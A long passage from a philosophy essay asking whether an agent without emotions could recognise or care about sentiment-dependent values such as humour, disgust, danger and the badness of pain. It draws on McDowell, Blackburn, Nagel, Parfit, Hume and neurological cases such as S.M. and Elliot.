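In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), Wiggins describes how such categories could develop. He thinks values and responses come in pairs, such as the funny and amusement. People laugh, point out to one another what they are laughing at, dismiss some laughter as nervous or too easily won, and start to notice jokes they once missed. Their sense of humour and their idea of what is funny change together. Wiggins doesn't try to define the funny without amusement, or amusement without the funny. He says he wants to explain value "by displaying its actual involvement with the sentiments" (quoted in Rossi and Tappolet, *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*).

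### What a joke deserves

J.L. Mackie, the best-known modern sceptic about values, argued in his 1977 book *Ethics* that ordinary value judgements are claims about the world and that all of them are false. He thought an objective value would have to be unlike anything else in the universe, because recognising it would be enough both to show people that they should pursue it and to make them do so.

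McDowell (1985), in *Values and Secondary Qualities*, agrees with Mackie that people experience value as something in the world to which they are sensitive. But he thinks Mackie wrongly assumes that a real value would be like shape, which we can describe without mentioning how it looks or feels to anyone. McDowell thinks it is more like colour. We can't explain what red is without mentioning how red things look, but a postbox's redness is still there for people to see. *Response Dependence* describes theories of this kind as offering a "qualified realism".

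McDowell also insists on a difference between colours and values. It would be odd to ask whether a tomato deserves to look red, but people often argue about whether a joke deserves a laugh. In his *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), McDowell links values with responses that are "not merely elicited but merited."

This difference weakens the comparison more than McDowell seems to think. Colour is a reassuring model because we know roughly how a surface, light and an eye produce an experience of red. We have no similar account of how a joke merits amusement, so the comparison doesn't help with what a sceptic most wants explained. McDowell answers in the 1985 paper that we understand our own fear by seeing it as a response to things that merit fear, and that we couldn't keep understanding it this way if we believed that nothing merited it. That may be true, but Olson's doubt about D'Arms and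 Jacobson applies here too, since a way of understanding ourselves could be indispensable and still be wrong.

In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) argues that McDowell has to choose between defending the reality of values and answering Mackie. The problem depends on which people set the standard. Suppose a virus changes human eyes so that ripe tomatoes look grey to everyone. On what philosophers call a rigid standard, "red" means "looks red to people as they actually are now", so the tomatoes are still red after the virus. On a flexible standard, "red" means "looks red to people, whatever they are like at the time", so the tomatoes are no longer red.

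McDowell chooses the rigid standard for values. "People as they are" includes their capacity to recognise value, so the possibility of people who lack that capacity doesn't worry him. He says Mackie doubted that there was anything to recognise, and was never attacking the "crazy idea" that values would move someone who is blind to them. The indifference of someone who can't recognise value therefore proves nothing either way. McDowell adds that our understanding of values is still imperfect, and that a person may, through no fault of their own, be unable to see the force of a good argument. The guest who misses the joke could be in that position.

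But other species could set rigid standards too. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us. If a species had an emotion we lack, and certain arrangements of stones merited it, then by McDowell's reasoning those arrangements would have a real value that humans miss. He can accept this, because he defends plain truth and not merely what is "true for us", and both species can be right. But the guest's limitation then looks much like one of ours. Few people feel that their lives are poorer because they can't see what bees see, and the guest could say the same about jokes.

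### Seeing value without caring

Simon Blackburn lists several further differences between value and colour in *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value* (1985), which appeared in the same volume as McDowell's paper.

- Nobody who understands moral words thinks that two actions could be alike in every other way while one was right and the other wrong. But someone can use colour words perfectly well without knowing that colours depend on the physical make-up of surfaces.
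- When people stop seeing colours, doctors can look for the fault in the eye or the brain. We know of no organ that picks up value in a similar way.
- If human vision changed for good so that everything blue looked red, the world would arguably contain no more blue things. If everyone came to approve of cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong.
- People can see colours perfectly well and take no interest in them. If value were like colour, there could be a society whose members saw exactly which actions were good and didn't care.

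In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram uses rhyming verse to add a difference between values and colours. A coat of paint changes an object's colour and how people see it, but leaves the object underneath as it was. If values were like colours, we should be able to do something similar to them, but we can't make a betrayal loyal by changing how it looks and leaving the act itself as it was.

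McDowell can answer some of these points by appealing to merit. Cruelty merits condemnation whatever people come to feel, and covering up a betrayal doesn't change what the betrayal merits. He never claimed that value was like colour in every way, but each such answer makes his position rely less on the comparison.

Blackburn's imaginary society raises the harder question of whether the guest's indifference shows that it doesn't recognise that the joke is funny. If someone could recognise what is funny and not care about it at all, the guest might be such an agent, and its indifference would be no evidence that it fails to recognise the humour. But caring might be part of recognising a value, as McDowell's view about grasping a concept such as "shameful" suggests. In that case the guest certainly doesn't recognise that the joke is funny, but we would be saying so partly because it doesn't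 care, so we couldn't use this failure to explain its indifference.

### Feelings as a way of finding out

If a value didn't depend on our feelings, an agent without emotions would have something more definite to miss. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, while defending a theory on which value depends on our responses. By "The Authority of Affect" (2001), he had come to think such theories couldn't explain why feelings carry authority for us.

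Suppose you suddenly want to walk down to the sea. Unless something about the sea appeals to you, the desire is only an urge, like an urge to count lamp posts. Feeling the water's appeal makes sense of the desire. Now suppose that this appeal is just the water's tendency to cause that feeling. You would then learn from the feeling only that the sea causes such feelings in you, which seems too little to make sense of wanting to go there. Johnston concludes that the feeling reveals an appeal that the sea has independently of the feeling.

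Johnston's complaint is reasonable against a theory that mentions only causes. It is less damaging to McDowell, who can say that delight makes sense of the desire to go to the sea because the sea merits delight. Johnston's conclusion also goes further than his evidence, since delight would make going to the sea seem sensible even if the sea had no independent appeal.

Tappolet and Mauro Rossi give a fuller account of how emotions could make us aware of independent values. They hold that whether a person is admirable doesn't depend on what anybody thinks or feels. Only our concept of the admirable depends on emotion, because we have nothing more basic to go on than our own admiration when we try to find out who is admirable. That admiration is appropriate if it is accurate.

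Some philosophers think of emotions as perceptual experiences of value. Both emotions and sense perceptions feel like something, and nobody can have either just by deciding to. Both can persist even when a person knows they are misleading, as when someone fears a spider she knows is harmless. The comparison also helps explain how infants and animals, who may not be able to judge that anything is dangerous, can be afraid.

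Admiration can mislead, just as perception can. On their account, your admiration for a friend justifies you in believing she is admirable as long as you have no reason to distrust the feeling. People learn what distorts their feelings by comparing their reactions at different times and with those of others, much as they learn that coloured lighting is bad for choosing paint.

If this theory is right, the guest lacks something like a sense, and what it misses would exist even without humans. But Street's evolutionary argument then becomes a serious problem. Rossi and Tappolet respond with a version of the third-factor argument, in which one factor explains both why natural selection gave us a response and why that response tends to be accurate. Fear is a promising case. Injury kills animals, so selection favoured those that feared what could injure them, and such things were often dangerous.

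The third factor is much harder to identify for amusement. If laughter spread because it helped our ancestors play safely or make friends, that seems unrelated to whether jokes are funny independently of us. So the theory is most convincing about danger, which the guest already has good reason to avoid.

Rossi and Tappolet also think that evaluative facts consist of natural facts, and that the natural properties involved may form a long list of alternatives. One joke might be funny because of a pun, another because of a pause. The guest could know every item on the list without seeing why they belong together. If the items share only the fact that they merit human amusement, the value no longer looks independent of human feeling. If they share something else, the guest might be able to discover it.

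### The leaping tiger

Tappolet's theory implies that fear can tell us that something is dangerous. Philosophers known as reactive theorists, among them Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin, think this gets the order wrong. When a tiger leaps at you, they say, you first recognise the danger and then respond to it with fear. Díaz and Tappolet, in *Reasons for Fear*, reconstruct their argument in eight steps, which come down to these:

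1. Fear is a response, and people have responses for reasons.
2. A person's reason for fearing something is always that it seems dangerous to her.
3. Nothing can be her reason unless she is aware of it.
4. So she is already aware of the danger when she becomes afraid, and fear can't be what makes her aware of it.

If the argument works, someone who could never feel fear would be as good at recognising danger as anyone else. She might be slower to run away, but she wouldn't be missing any knowledge.

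Díaz and Tappolet reject the second step. They say the fact that a tiger is about to attack you is reason enough to be afraid, and you can grasp that fact without first classifying the tiger as dangerous. They also ask what the earlier awareness of danger is supposed to be. If it is a feeling, it already looks like an emotion, unless it is some mysterious extra kind of state. Massin avoids this difficulty by allowing many kinds of awareness, including beliefs, perceptions, memories and imaginings.

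Much of the dispute concerns how people talk. Müller points out that we speak of emotions as directed towards things, but of perceptions as perceptions *of* things. But we also say that someone is afraid *of* the tiger. When Díaz and Tappolet searched an American English corpus of over a billion words, they found no cases of "fear directed towards" something or of several similar phrases. This is a good reply to Müller's argument from ordinary language, but neither the argument nor the reply is much evidence of what happens in the half-second after someone sees a tiger.

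Even if fear reveals danger to us, the guest might learn of it in another way. A nurse's unease about a patient may alert her to a danger before she can say what is wrong, but a monitor might have alerted her sooner. Díaz and Tappolet accept that people sometimes believe a thing is dangerous before they fear it, so fear isn't the only way to find out. To show that the guest can't recognize danger, they would need the stronger claim that nobody could understand what danger is without ever having been afraid. D'Arms's argument about how much risk is enough supports something like that claim, but it doesn't depend on treating fear as a kind of perception.

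### The patient in the next bed

Pain may be a better candidate than fear for a feeling that reveals a value to everyone. It is usually classed as a sensation, not an emotion, so an agent without emotions could in principle feel it. In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) argues that physical pain is bad from any point of view, not only for the person who has it.

He relies on a distinction between two kinds of reason. An *agent-relative* reason refers back to the person who has it, as when each person has a reason to pursue her own interests. An *agent-neutral* reason doesn't refer back in this way, so if there is such a reason to reduce suffering, everyone has it, whoever is suffering. Nagel's argument runs roughly as follows:

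1. People in severe pain want it to stop. They don't need any training to want this, and it doesn't depend on their other aims.
2. When we consider someone's pain without taking anyone's side, we can say that it gives nobody a reason to stop it, that it gives only her a reason, or that it gives everybody a reason.
3. It is very hard to believe that nobody has a reason. We can't seriously deny that a person has a reason to take her hand off a hot stove.
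4. It is also hard to believe that only she has one. What she minds is the pain itself, and the fact that it is hers plays no part in what makes it bad.
5. So, unless we have some special reason to think otherwise, we should conclude that everyone has a reason to want the pain to stop.

In Nagel's example, two people are in a burns ward. One understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want morphine, but can't see any reason to want his groaning neighbour to get some. Nagel thinks only a philosopher could find this puzzling. He writes that the right attitude, seen from outside, is that "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

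He claims that denying this isn't credible, though he doesn't call it self-contradictory. He says it is up to the denier to explain why an experience everyone finds horrible should matter only to the person who has it.

Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that even if the two patients' pains are equally awful, it doesn't follow that the awfulness of either gives everyone a reason. Nagel would also have to show that awfulness is itself agent-neutral. Two mothers may love their children equally, yet each may have more reason to look after her own child than the other's.

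The objection shows that the fourth step doesn't prove the fifth. But Nagel can reply that the comparison with mothers is misleading, because a mother's reason depends on the child being hers, while a burn seems bad no matter whose skin it is. His case depends on whether people find this as obvious as he does, and most probably would if they were in the ward.

### A man who doesn't mind his future agony

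In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that not all reasons come from desires. He imagines a case in which he knows that a future event will cause him agony but, after thinking carefully about all the facts, has no desire to avoid the agony. Nor would it interfere with anything else he wants.

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid all their own future agony.
2. If a person's reasons came only from what he wants now, or would want after careful thought about the facts, a man like this would have no such reason.
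3. So reasons don't come only from what people want in this sense.

One objection is that nobody could be like this, because agony includes desperately wanting it to stop. But the man will have that desire only during the agony, and he can know this now without feeling anything about it. Someone who thinks reasons come from desires could count his future desires too, but would then have to explain why a desire he doesn't yet have gives him a reason today. Parfit would say that the agony gives him the reason, because of what it will be like.

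Street could deny the first premise, as she does when she defends coherent eccentrics. Parfit can't refute her without relying on that premise. But the premise is at least as secure as her theory of reasons, and many people would give up the theory first.

Parfit's argument alone doesn't show that the dinner guest has a reason to relieve suffering, because it concerns a person's own future agony and the guest will have none. Nagel's argument covers other people's pain, but someone could accept it and still think that only agents who care about suffering have reasons to relieve it. If both arguments succeed, someone's agony gives the guest a reason to relieve it, whatever the guest wants and whether or not the guest shares the feeling.

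### An agent that has never hurt

Whether the guest could see this reason is less clear. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room but has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Many people think she learns something new when she first sees red. The guest could be in the same position with pain. It might know how burns damage tissue and how nerves carry signals, and be able to predict exactly how loudly someone will scream, but still not know what makes the experience so bad.

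A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, but we would still expect them to fetch painkillers for their friends. They can rely on what other people tell them, and they have usually felt grief, fear or nausea, so they have some idea of what it is like to want an experience to end. An agent without emotions that has never felt any of these things has only other people's reports to rely on.

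An agent without emotions could treat people's reports of pain as evidence. Nagel thinks that someone considering pain from a detached point of view should adopt the sufferer's own attitude to it. The agent could reason that those who know pain best, including people who disagree about almost everything else, find it terrible without having been taught to. It could then believe that there is a reason to relieve pain, just as a colour-blind electrician believes his colleague about which wire is red.

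However, the guest could also take the reports to show only that humans have an exceptionally strong desire to escape pain, much as some badly want rare stamps. Nagel would reply that pain is bad in itself, and that this is why people want it to stop. Someone who has been burned may find this obvious, but the guest can't check it against any experience of its own.

The guest could reach the wrong conclusion without reasoning badly, because it wouldn't know what pain is like. Nagel and Parfit could say that it had a reason it couldn't see. This supports the view that an agent without feeling can miss something real. But it also means that the value of relieving pain could hold for every rational agent even if some of them couldn't discover it by reason alone.

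### Whoever is listening

Even if Nagel and Parfit are completely right about pain, their arguments don't give the guest a reason to care about comedy. Pain is bad because of how it feels, but if the sentimentalist is right, a joke is good because of something about the joke, which a tired listener can miss entirely. An argument like Nagel's might show that the pleasure of laughing is good, whoever has it. But like Singer and de Lazari-Radek's hedonism, it would give the guest no reason to prefer a good joke to a feeble one that people enjoyed just as much.

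If agony seems to hurt, it does hurt. A joke, by contrast, can seem funny and turn out to be weak, and people then disagree about whether it merited the laughter. Nagel avoids that kind of dispute by choosing pains that don't depend on questions about what is worth wanting or doing. Shame usually does depend on them. A person ashamed of her accent may be right to wonder whether she has anything to be ashamed of, but a person with a burned hand has no reason to wonder whether the burn merits pain.

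Nagel doesn't extend his claim about pain to everything people care about. If someone badly wants to be able to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart, he thinks she has a reason to practise, but the rest of us have little or no reason to want her to succeed. We can understand her reason from outside without sharing it. It sounds right to many people that a pain ought to stop, whoever is having it, but it is plainly false that the guest ought to hear the joke. Nagel leaves open whether beauty might have a value that doesn't depend on anyone's interest in it, which would strengthen the case about the canyon more than the case about the joke.

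The argument from pain could even count against the value based on shame, because shame hurts, sometimes badly. If the guest came to recognise a reason to relieve suffering but could recognise no other human value, it would have a reason to give the swindler the drug that removes his shame. A sentimentalist would object that his shame is fitting, since what he did was shameful. But the guest couldn't learn why that mattered from Nagel and Parfit's arguments about pain.

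## Can an agent without an emotion use the concept tied to it?

In his essay "The Sceptic", David Hume imagines a mathematician whose only pleasure in reading Virgil's *Aeneid* is tracing Aeneas's voyage from Troy to Italy on a map. He understands every Latin word, and because he knows the geography, he even has a clearer idea of the story than many readers who love the poem. But Hume says that he is ignorant of its beauty, and would be even if he had "the science and understanding of an angel."

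According to Hume, the mathematician knows everything in the *Aeneid*. Hume thinks the poem's beauty lies in the reader's sentiment and not in the text, and he notes that Euclid explained every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty. If he is right, a longer commentary on the poem wouldn't help the mathematician see its beauty.

Hume's mathematician might lack the skill to recognise beautiful verse. Suppose a friend shows him twenty lines, ten by Virgil and ten by a clumsy imitator, and asks which are beautiful. Hume doesn't say how he would do, but a patient mathematician might do quite well by studying the metre and reading what critics have praised for centuries. Even if he got all twenty right, he might still lack the interest to keep reading once Aeneas landed in Italy.

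The dinner guest is in a harder position than the mathematician, who enjoys maps and has presumably been sad or in love, so he has feelings to draw on when critics call a passage moving. The guest has never felt anything, and a well-known argument suggests that it couldn't acquire even the skill.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell gave the argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He was attacking non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements express attitudes and don't describe anything. On a common version of this view, a word like "kind" combines a description of someone's behaviour with the speaker's approval. McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider who observes a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue. If the description can be separated from the approval, the outsider could use the description alone to work out which actions the community would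 praise, including new kinds of action. McDowell doubts that this is always possible.

Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, breaks the reasoning into four premises, which in plainer words are these:

1. People genuinely apply at least some moral concepts, and don't merely cheer and boo.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, someone who genuinely applies a concept is responding to a kind of thing that we could pick out without evaluating anything.
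3. If there is such a kind, an outsider could in principle learn what the concept covers.
4. There is at least one of these concepts whose coverage an outsider could never learn.

If all four are true, non-cognitivism is false. Only the fourth premise matters for the guest, which doesn't care whether non-cognitivism is true.

McDowell supports it with an argument about patterns. Things alike in every other way can't differ in value. This principle, called supervenience, is behind Blackburn's first contrast between value and colour. But it doesn't follow that all funny things have something in common besides being funny. However many we list, we might find no other way to group them. Someone with no grasp of the funny would then have no pattern to follow in judging a new joke. Blackburn called this supposed lack of pattern *shapelessness*. As Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context*,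 McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it, not to have proved it.

Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell also used some of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add two but writes 1,004 and 1,008 after reaching 1,000. The pupil thinks he is going on as before, and the examples he has already worked through don't force him to go on differently. Blomberg thinks the argument is better without this appeal to Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's point applies to every concept, including "add two", so it can't show anything special about values. It also threatens the third premise, because an outsider who had found the right pattern might still continue it wrongly.

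McDowell says an outsider need not share a community's admiration to learn the concept tied to it. In the passage Blomberg quotes, the outsider who fails is one who proceeds "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration." Trying to make sense of the admiration is a weaker requirement than the one Yao draws from McDowell, that people must have partly taken on the values themselves. The guest can certainly try, but it is less clear whether a being that feels nothing could succeed.

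### A rule for the disgusting

Suppose the guest decides to manage without understanding anybody's disgust and writes a rule. A thing is disgusting if it is:

- a bodily fluid or bodily waste
- rotting flesh or food
- vermin

The psychologist Gordon Allport supplied a good test of rules like this. People swallow their own saliva all day, but someone asked to spit into a clean glass and then drink it will probably refuse. The rule doesn't distinguish between saliva in the mouth and saliva in the glass. The guest could add that a bodily fluid counts only once it has left the body, but then a child's tears on her father's sleeve would be disgusting, so the guest makes an exception for tears. That exception would also cover a jug of tears collected from forty strangers and served as a drink, which most people would find disgusting without consulting a rule.

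The rule also leaves out things that only look disgusting. In a 1986 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people were less keen on fudge shaped like dog faeces than on the same fudge in an ordinary shape. If the guest adds "or anything that looks like these", the rule wrongly covers a beetle-shaped brooch.

People may be mistaken to find the fudge disgusting, as they may be with the soup in the new bedpan. But the guest can't use the rule to find out, because it has to know whether they are mistaken before it can decide whether the rule needs changing.

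This shows that a short rule doesn't capture the disgusting, but it doesn't prove that the disgusting has no pattern, since a much longer rule might work. As Väyrynen explains, shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so a pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words would still count against it. He says he has seen no direct argument for it. The strongest conclusion he has found explicitly defended is that shapelessness may be true for all we know, and he replies that it may also be false for all we know.

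### The hard-bitten man and the old lock

R.M. Hare, a non-cognitivist and one of McDowell's main targets, saw no difficulty in learning such a concept from outside. In a 1997 passage that Blomberg quotes, he imagines being a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that others call kind but doesn't value them. If he meets someone whose qualities are slightly different but "very like" the familiar ones, he can confidently predict that people who value kindness will call her kind too.

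Blomberg thinks Hare misses the point by assuming that "kind" has a descriptive sense for the hard-bitten man to extend, which is exactly what McDowell was questioning. The words "very like" are also a problem, because the jug of tears is like the damp sleeve in one way and like the glass of spit in another, and someone has to know which likeness matters. Hare's man would probably know, but he is a human being who must at some time have been glad of a kindness, an experience the guest lacks.

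Blackburn's reply to McDowell, from the same year, is better, and it suits the funny particularly well. If people share a tendency to be amused by certain things, Blackburn wouldn't be surprised that they could find nothing uniting those things except that they amuse people, because human beings are complicated. So even if the funny has no pattern of its own, we needn't conclude that people who laugh are detecting a special property, since we should expect to find no pattern if comedy is a matter of how people react.

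A worn lock works in a similar way. A filed-down key, a bent hairpin and the handle of one particular coffee spoon all open it. Someone who examined only these objects might never work out what they have in common. But someone with the lock could try each object, and someone with an accurate enough drawing of the lock could work out which objects would open it without trying them.

An agent without a sense of humor could still understand how the human one works. It could study people until it understood how they react to jokes, and then work out how they would react to a new one. It wouldn't need to find anything that all jokes share. If Blackburn is right, the shapelessness of jokes, meaning their lack of a common feature, is a problem only for an outsider who looks at the jokes and ignores the people laughing at them.

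McDowell could object that this only lets the guest predict what will amuse people, not judge what merits amusement. That is true of a crude forecast, but people correct their own reactions, and the guest could study those corrections too. It could predict which jokes people would later be embarrassed to have laughed at, and which criticisms would change their minds. With a good enough model of human reflection, the guest would reach verdicts close to those of the best human judges, and I can't see what would make this impossible in principle for an agent without feelings.

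### What a child learns

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, hold that any concept people can learn must have a pattern. They were writing about moral concepts, and they don't suppose that the pattern is simple. For example, we learn that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we hear that she broke it to save a life, then change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result.

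Their argument starts from the fact that nobody learns a word by hearing it applied to everything. A child hears "funny" a limited number of times and then uses it of new things, and other people mostly agree with her. Suppose that remarks differed in only ten yes-or-no features, which would make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible kinds of remark. If a coin toss decided whether each kind was funny, a child who knew the verdict on 1,000 of them would have no better than an even chance with any of the other 24. Children do much better than that, so there must be a pattern for them to pick up, even if they could never say what it is.

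McDowell could answer that the child picks up the funniness itself. But she hears only words and tones of voice and sees only faces, so something about these must be guiding her. The lock example suggests that once she notices that adults say "funny" when she feels like laughing, she can test each new remark on herself without having to find anything the remarks share. Her success therefore doesn't show that the guest could learn the word the same way. The guest would have to study human reactions from outside, and might need far more examples.

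The same comparison helps with another objection to shapelessness. Jackson and his colleagues argue that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that predication supervenes on nature, which says roughly that words apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) offers a limited defence. A defender can point out that the coffee spoon opens the lock because of the shape of its handle, even if that shape has little in common with the hairpin's. Each joke could likewise be funny because of what it is like, without all jokes sharing a feature.

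### Chairs and lewd songs

Perhaps shapelessness has nothing in particular to do with value. Väyrynen argues that if evaluative words are shapeless, so are a wide variety of others, such as "pain" and "belief". A human being and an octopus might both be in pain without sharing any relevant physical property, and philosophers of mind have long accepted this.

The concept of a chair raises a similar problem. It is hard to say what a throne, a beanbag and a dentist's chair have in common without using the idea of a chair or a seat. A visitor that floated and never sat would find the word difficult, but it could presumably learn it without having legs. It would have to find out what sitting is and why people with tired legs want to do it.

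This matters to philosophers who think that concepts such as "cruel" are irreducibly *thick*, meaning that nobody can split them into a description and a separate evaluation. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that these philosophers must accept shapelessness and also hold that a thick concept is evaluative in itself. If Väyrynen is right, they can't use shapelessness as evidence that a concept is evaluative, since "chair" might be shapeless too.

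Väyrynen also doubts that thick words have evaluation in their meaning at all. His best-known example, from his 2013 book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, is "lewd". Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexually explicit songs may be reluctant to call a cabaret lewd, but just as reluctant to say that it *isn't* lewd, because that could suggest she would disapprove if it were. Since denying that the word applies can still suggest disapproval, Väyrynen thinks that speakers usually convey the disapproval by using the word, and that it isn't part of what the word means.

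If "disgusting" works like this, the guest can call the jug of tears disgusting without feeling aversion or misusing the word. Its listeners might misjudge its feelings, as they might if it said "lewd". The comparison is not perfect, because sentimentalists explain the disgusting as what merits disgust, and it is hard to see what the word would mean without any reference to disgust. But one can think that something merits a feeling without having felt it, as when a woman who has never been in love thinks that her sister's husband deserves to be loved.

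Blomberg calls McDowell's argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often. It does seem weak as an argument that the guest could never apply these concepts correctly. It rests on an unproven claim about patterns, and even if that claim is true, the guest can study both people and jokes.

### Why anyone would sort things that way

Suppose two visitors without emotions are tested on a thousand new jokes, and both agree every time with a panel of excellent human judges about which are funny. One visitor has learned only to predict such panels' judgments. It can't explain why people keep track of which remarks are funny, and it would have been just as willing to learn which remarks contain an even number of vowels.

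Its companion knows why the jokes work. It can explain that the third one needed a shorter pause, or that people laughed at the ninth because it let them admit something embarrassing. It knows that laughing together makes strangers less wary of each other. It could suggest a better last line and defend the suggestion to a comedian. Bernard Williams described a human version of this in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A sympathetic observer can understand a community's concept well enough to anticipate how its members will use it, and even join their discussions, although the concept isn't really his own.

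McDowell was asking for this second kind of understanding, which the panel predictor lacks. But this understanding is still different from inherent interest. A scholar with no religious belief may know a community's food laws, and the reasons for them, so well that its members ask her about unfamiliar foods, and still eat whatever she likes. Similarly, the visitor that understands comedy might delete its notes once there were no more humans to talk to, while the panel predictor might go on sorting remarks because it liked sorting. The examiner couldn't tell from their scores which visitor would continue.

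The test is no better at detecting a person's interest in humor. A man who laughs loudly at feeble puns and never smiles at great comedies would do very badly on it, but he may love jokes more than any of the judges do, and may be the first to save the comic novel from the fire.

The guest might seem unable even to identify the right verdict when a new style of comedy divides the judges evenly. A human critic can listen again, notice whether she is amused, and ask herself whether she ought to be. The guest can predict how each judge will vote and perhaps which of them will change their minds within ten years. If being funny is just a matter of what good judges would eventually agree on, those predictions may be all it needs, and it could know the answer before they do. If there is more to being funny than that, the guest has no reaction of its own to start from, though the critic's reaction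 doesn't guarantee that she is right either.

### The woman who picked up the snake

Neurologists have studied a woman, known as S.M., who comes close to lacking fear. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala helps people respond to threats. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), by Justin Feinstein, Ralph Adolphs, Antonio Damasio and Daniel Tranel, describes their attempts to frighten her.

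They took her to an exotic pet shop, walked her through a haunted house and showed her clips from frightening films. They also gave her fear questionnaires and had her record her emotions in an electronic diary for three months. She showed almost no fear throughout, but did report other emotions. In the haunted house she laughed at the actors playing monsters, and alarmed one of them by poking him in the head.

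Her behaviour at the pet shop bears most directly on the concept of danger. S.M. had told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. In the shop she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes and stroked it. She asked fifteen times whether she could touch the larger ones, although an employee kept telling her they weren't safe, and somebody had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch things she said she hated and knew were dangerous, she told them she was curious.

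The same paper reports that a man once held a knife to her throat in a park at night, and that she walked past the park again the next day. She had no trouble recognising that such events threatened her life. She also said that most people would probably find the film clips frightening.

So S.M. can apparently classify things as dangerous, and predict other people's fear, while feeling very little herself. This fits the view that someone can apply a concept without the emotion tied to it. It is less clear whether the concept has lost its point for her, as D'Arms's argument about how much risk is enough might lead one to expect. Plenty of people with ordinary fear handle dangerous animals out of curiosity, and her damage may also have made it harder for her to hold back from things that interest her. The researchers were measuring her fear, not her command of the word "dangerous", and didn't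 ask her to sort a hundred unfamiliar activities or to say whether children should head the ball in soccer.

S.M. also knows what fear is like. She remembered being terrified as a child when a large dog cornered her, probably before the disease had done its damage. She grew up among people who used the word "dangerous" with feeling, so she may have learned the word in the usual way and kept it.

She can still feel fear, too. In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (2013), Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and twins with similar damage to breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three had panic attacks, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. S.M. had stayed calm in front of snakes and knives, but she still panicked when the threat came from inside her body.

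Her case is therefore evidence about a person who is rarely afraid, but much weaker evidence about an agent that never is. She felt curiosity and excitement when she reached for the tarantula, and the dinner guest has never felt either emotion.

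## Can a rational agent lack all feeling and still care about anything?

The dinner guest has no emotions, yet it guards a mineral collection. The argument that sentimental values are merely human depends on both parts of that description. If an agent without emotions couldn't care about anything, the guest would be no better than a pure calculator, and its indifference to jokes would just be part of its indifference to everything. Saying that the guest wants its minerals doesn't show that such an agent is possible.

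### A judge without passions

Roderick Firth's 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" seems to describe an agent like this. Firth proposed that to call an act right is to make a claim about how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can imagine them vividly. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

Firth's ideal observer is "dispassionate" only in the sense that it can't have emotions directed at particular individuals as such, like jealousy, self-love and personal hatred. It could be angry that someone hurt a child, as a stranger might be, but not that someone hurt *its* child, as a mother might be. It is "disinterested" in a similar sense. It can want the best player to win, but can't want its nephew to win because he is its nephew.

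If we strengthen the definition to rule out every emotion, it is hard to see why the observer would react at all. If it watched a man kick a dog, it might judge that the kick is wrong, but Firth can't rely on that judgement, because he is using the observer's reactions to explain what "wrong" means. It couldn't be indignant. It might prefer that people not kick dogs, but another observer, equally informed and impartial, might prefer the opposite, and their knowledge and impartiality wouldn't show which of them was mistaken. Firth's phrase "otherwise normal" helps explain why the observer would react, because a normal person who vividly imagines the dog's pain will be upset.

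In a 1955 reply to Firth, Richard Brandt doubted that even emotional observers would all react alike. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona and reported that many of them saw nothing wrong with a children's game in which captured birds often suffered broken bones and died. They didn't deny that the birds felt pain, and Brandt couldn't find any other factual belief that clearly explained why they disagreed with him. If ideal observers could differ in this way, their reactions would depend on what they were already disposed to feel, as well as on the facts. When Brandt later drew up his own list of traits, he asked only that the observer be calm, which assumes that the observer has emotions.

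Adam Smith's impartial spectator has an obvious reason to react, because he sympathises. In an example from *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* (Kauppinen, 2009), Paul helps John move house and drags John's new television up the stairs. When Paul moves, John refuses to help because he would rather stay at home and watch the television. A simple version of Hume's view, on which we disapprove because we share Paul's displeasure, doesn't explain why we might still disapprove if Paul were so good-natured that he felt none. Smith can explain it, because on his view we imagine being in John's place, find that we wouldn't want to stay at home, and disapprove of John because he does.

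The guest could also imagine being in John's place. It might work out that it would lose a useful ally by refusing, or that Paul would never find out. But it would learn only what it would choose, given its goals, and it would have no resentment or gratitude to judge John with. So we can't use Smith's spectator, or Firth's observer as he defined it, to show that an unfeeling agent could care.

### The man who couldn't choose a date

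Antonio Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes people whose emotions were damaged. One of them, whom he calls Elliot, was in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot still did very well on intelligence tests and had a good memory. But at work he could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his job, put his savings into bad ventures and went bankrupt, and his marriage ended.

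Damasio noticed that Elliot told this story without showing distress. Elliot said pictures of burning houses and drowning people no longer affected him as such things once had. In the laboratory he listed many sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

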